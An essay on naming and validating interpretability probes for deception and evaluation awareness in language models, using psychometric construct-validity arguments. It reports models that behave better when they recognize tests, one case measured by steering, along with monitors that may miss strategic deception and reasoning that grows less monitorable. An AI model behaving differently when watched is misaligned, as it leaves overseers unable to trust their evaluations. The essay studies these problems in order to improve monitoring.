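Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows why the difference matters. In Siberia in the winter of 1734–35, Johann Georg Gmelin read −120 °F on a mercury thermometer. The reading was far too low because mercury freezes at about −38 °F and shrinks as it freezes. If temperature had meant the height of the mercury, the reading would have been correct. People could discover the mistake because they treated the thermometer as one way of measuring temperature. A probe also returns a number, even for text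 very different from anything its builder tried it on.

### The case for a construct

Spiker and McCandless, two psychologists who favored the operational approach, wanted to replace validation with a list of how strongly each test predicts other observed variables. Such a list would take endless work if every new test needed its own studies, so they allowed psychologists to apply what they know about an established test's predictive power to a new test that predicts scores on the established one.

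Cronbach and Meehl reply that this is accurate only if the tests correlate so highly that neither has appreciable reliable variance of its own. A calculation shows why the condition has to be so strict. Suppose an established lie probe correlates 0.50 with some later behavior, and a new probe correlates 0.85 with the established one. If the rest of the new score is pure noise, the new probe will correlate about 0.43 with the behavior. If the rest is reliable, it may have its own relation to the behavior, and the correlation could lie anywhere in this range:

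0.85 × 0.50 ± √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.50²)] = 0.425 ± 0.456

If two probes correlate at 0.85 and the first correlates at 0.5 with a third variable, the second probe's correlation with that variable can be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.88, so it could even be negative. If the probes correlate at 0.95, the range is still 0.20 to 0.75. Even the tightest cluster of deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues found included correlations as low as 0.84. An operationalist would have to treat those probes as separate variables or study what they have in common, which is construct validation.

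The other difficulty is prediction. A counselor may know that test X predicts sweaty palms after a failed exam, but counselors seldom need to predict sweaty palms. More often they need to predict how a student will cope with a situation in which nobody has tried test X, and for that they have to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general.

The Pd scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, was derived from patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. In later results, Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also had raised scores. Cronbach and Meehl say that clinicians who know the scale would readily guess both results, and they invite the reader to write a description of observable behavior that covers both the hunters and the actors. Clinicians can guess the results without such a description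 because they have a rough theory of what sort of person scores high.

Strict operationalism would also create a separate concept for each way of measuring, so Noël's 36 pairs of framings would define 36 concepts of evaluation awareness. Every score would then be correct by definition. If deception is whatever Natarajan and colleagues' probe scores highly, the Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer was deceptive, and anyone who retrained the probe to stop flagging it would be changing the concept rather than correcting a mistake.

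### What operationalists can reply

An operationalist can say that a score is wrong if someone ran the procedure badly, for instance by reading layer 19 instead of layer 20, or if the score is a poor estimate of the average over many repetitions. But neither kind of error explains what went wrong with the frozen thermometer, which Gmelin may have read correctly.

The operationalist can say that there are 36 concepts until someone shows that the framings give the same scores. Bridgman let physicists use one word for rod length and optical length where the two agree within error, as long as they remembered that the agreement was a finding and might fail elsewhere. That is good advice for directions with an average cosine of 0.37.

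The reply about new situations is more serious. Nobody has evidence about an untested situation, and calling a score "anxiety" doesn't add any. The counselor is extrapolating, and an operationalist can also extrapolate from the list of situations in which the score has worked. Cronbach and Meehl concede part of this, since they accept that a young construct may be only a summary of observable behavior. But they point out that even a summary involves guessing, because it implies that new cases with the same properties will behave like the old ones. In their example, an investigator notices that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate, and decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a block-design test with mimed instructions turns out to correlate with them too.

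A procedure is also a summary of this kind. The written procedure for a probe specifies the prompts and the layer but not the make of the chip, on the assumption that the chip doesn't affect the score. Nobody could have learned from the written procedure alone that wording matters as much as Noël found. A researcher needs some idea of what the score responds to in order to decide which changes leave the procedure "the same". The operational label is therefore best used provisionally, as Feest describes, to record where a score came from while what it measures is still undecided.

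### Monitoring with predictive validity alone

Sometimes a probe's users don't need to know what its score measures. For example, a company that runs coding agents might use a probe to choose which 1% of transcripts a person will read. The probe is useful if those transcripts contain many more violations than a random 1%, and the company can check this by having people read a sample from each group.

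*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, for example, describes a linear probe trained on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether the final response would be unsafe. The probe did significantly better than every method that used the text of the reasoning, including human readers and highly capable language models. This result is useful whether the probe responds to harmful intent or to the topic of the request.

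Predictive validity depends on the population of cases as well as on the probe. A monitor might flag 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones. If a tenth of the test transcripts are bad, 91% of its flags are correct. If in ordinary use only one transcript in a thousand is bad, 8% of its flags are correct, although its AUROC is the same.

A probe may also predict bad outcomes without carrying any information about what the model is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi ask when a probe supports a claim about an upcoming action and when it only describes the prompt or the contrast set. They tested three methods, including emotion directions in a blackmail scenario, on three families of models, and all three results were negative.

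A probe that detects only the situation can still score well at predicting misbehavior. Suppose agents misbehave in 20% of tasks that involve passwords and 1% of other tasks, and the two kinds of task are equally common. A probe that only recognizes password tasks then has an AUROC of about 0.75 for misbehavior, but it doesn't distinguish the password tasks where agents misbehave from those where they don't. It would be a reasonable way to choose transcripts for review, but if the company used it to halt agents before they acted, it would stop four harmless runs for every harmful one.

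Relations measured with behavioral tests may also fail to last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test understated their good behavior. But models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so it remained useful for comparing them. OpenAI also warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anyone relying on a probe's predictive record has the same reason to recheck it with each new model.

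### Pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers who study models' internals now judge their tools mainly by what the tools achieve. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now measures its progress by its performance on proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to that goal. They start with simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering, and develop more complex ones only when these fail.

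Google DeepMind's leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough.

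The label still matters here, because the 8% is evidence about ordinary use only if subtracting the direction made the model less likely to recognize a test. If it made the model less scrupulous in general, the steering produced the 8%. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. It also warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception.

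Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that success on a proxy task doesn't show when to expect success elsewhere. To know that, researchers must state which quantity they are estimating and whether their evidence determines it. Often the evidence only narrows the possibilities to a set of explanations that fit it equally well. Perfectly aliased labels pose this problem. They are like two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look alike and weigh the same, so that only a magnet shows the difference.

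They apply this to refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. An accurate probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

The two positions are fairly close. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking what happens on a different distribution, and Joshi and colleagues call their own tools complementary to the pragmatic approach. In practice, they divide over how much the important cases will differ from the ones researchers can test. Predictive validity is enough if people review a random sample of transcripts every week, because they will probably notice when a probe stops working. But nobody will notice the failure if nobody can label the important cases, so the best protection then is to have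 tested the rivals that could cause it.

Monitoring is moving toward cases that are hard to label. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team now puts more weight on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. If such a monitor was tested on cases where the written reasoning revealed what the model was doing, using it where the reasoning doesn't reveal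 this means predicting in a kind of case the tests didn't cover.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards a close match between the two activations. Some details in the texts are false. For example, the text for a passage about a dynasty may include a king who isn't in the passage.

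It is hard to keep a label operational for such a tool because its output is already in ordinary words. The researchers accept that they can't check its readings of evaluation awareness against the truth, so they tested whether the readings varied as expected. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after a rewrite made the inputs more realistic. They conclude that the tool can identify evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. But both comparisons may also have changed the format of the text, the rival explanation that Devbunova tested, so their phrase "NLA-measured evaluation awareness" (NLA is the tool's name) is safer.

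### Writing an operational label

A probe's name should stay operational while any of these conditions holds:

- Only one method supports the concept, however many probes that method has produced.
- Nobody has tested the serious rivals, or the test data can't separate them from the concept.
- The readings are unstable. If a reworded contrast set gives a substantially different direction, the concept's name doesn't pick out any particular score.
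- Measures disagree and nobody has tested an explanation. Hong's steering results on Llama are an example.

The label should identify the contrast set, the layer, the model and the range of cases used to test the score. Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe could be called "the instruction-pair score (Gemma 2 9B, layer 20)". A fuller definition would add the type of probe, the wording of the two instructions, the kind of statement that follows them, and the ten datasets that make up its tested range. Without that range, readers may repeat Gmelin's mistake and trust the score on cases where no one has tested it.

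The short name needs care because readers will remember it after they have forgotten the definition. By 1955, many studies had defined empathy operationally, as the ability to predict how a briefly observed person would answer a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he perceives anyone. Although the definition was exact, the scores were therefore not evidence of the insight into particular people that the word "empathy" suggests.

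Verbs carry implications too. "Detects" implies there is something to detect, "believes" and "intends" attribute states to the model, and "uses" makes a causal claim that needs an intervention to support it. "Scores higher on" is usually safe, and so is "predicts" if someone has checked the predictions on new cases.

Consider the sentence "Our probe detects when Gemma is trying to deceive the user." Here are three more careful versions, with invented figures in the predictive one:

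| Strength | Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | "Across ten datasets, the instruction-pair score (Gemma 2 9B, layer 20) separated responses labeled deceptive from those labeled honest with an AUROC between 0.374 and 0.984." | The scores and the datasets' labels |
| Predictive | "In last month's transcripts from this service, reviewers found false reports in 30% of those above the threshold and 1% of the rest." | Random samples from both groups, and reviewers who can't see the score |
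| Construct | "In Gemma 2 9B, the score measures instructed lying about well-known facts, and it varies little with likelihood, obedience or persona among answers that are equally truthful." | A test for each rival, stable scores across several writers' prompts, and agreement with a clearly different method |

The results for this probe support only the operational sentence. Even the construct sentence is weaker than the original, which would also need evidence about what the model was trying to do to the user.

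### When the label is an evasion

An operational label is honest only if people treat the score as nothing more than the probe's output. Suppose a company defines "deception score" in a footnote as the output of a certain probe, then cites low scores as a reason to release a model. That definition doesn't imply that the probe measures deception, but the release decision assumes that it does. If critics point out that the probe flags sarcasm, the company can reply that the score is only the probe's output, then later go back to citing it as evidence about deception.

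When "deception" is defined as whatever the probe reads, replacing the word with a meaningless name such as "Q7" is a quick way to check whether a claim relies on the ordinary meaning. "We sent the transcripts with the highest Q7 scores to reviewers, who found false reports in 30% of them" still makes sense. "We released the model because its Q7 scores were low" makes sense only once someone explains why Q7 matters, and that explanation will probably be a claim about deception in the ordinary sense, which needs evidence.

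Acting on weak evidence isn't dishonest in itself. A company with nothing better than the probe can say that it treats high scores as a possible sign of deception, how likely it thinks deception is in those cases, and which other explanations for the scores it hasn't tested. It should be more careful about relying on low scores, because a person can read a flagged transcript and correct the probe's mistakes, but may never look at the transcripts the probe didn't flag.

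Modest wording can also be a way to avoid a conclusion. The psychologist Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl answered that an inference from a pattern of correlations is more than speculation. If a valence probe had passed tests against its main rivals and agreed with several independent methods, a developer who kept calling it "contrast direction 12" to avoid thinking about the model's welfare would be using a neutral name to hide what the evidence supported.
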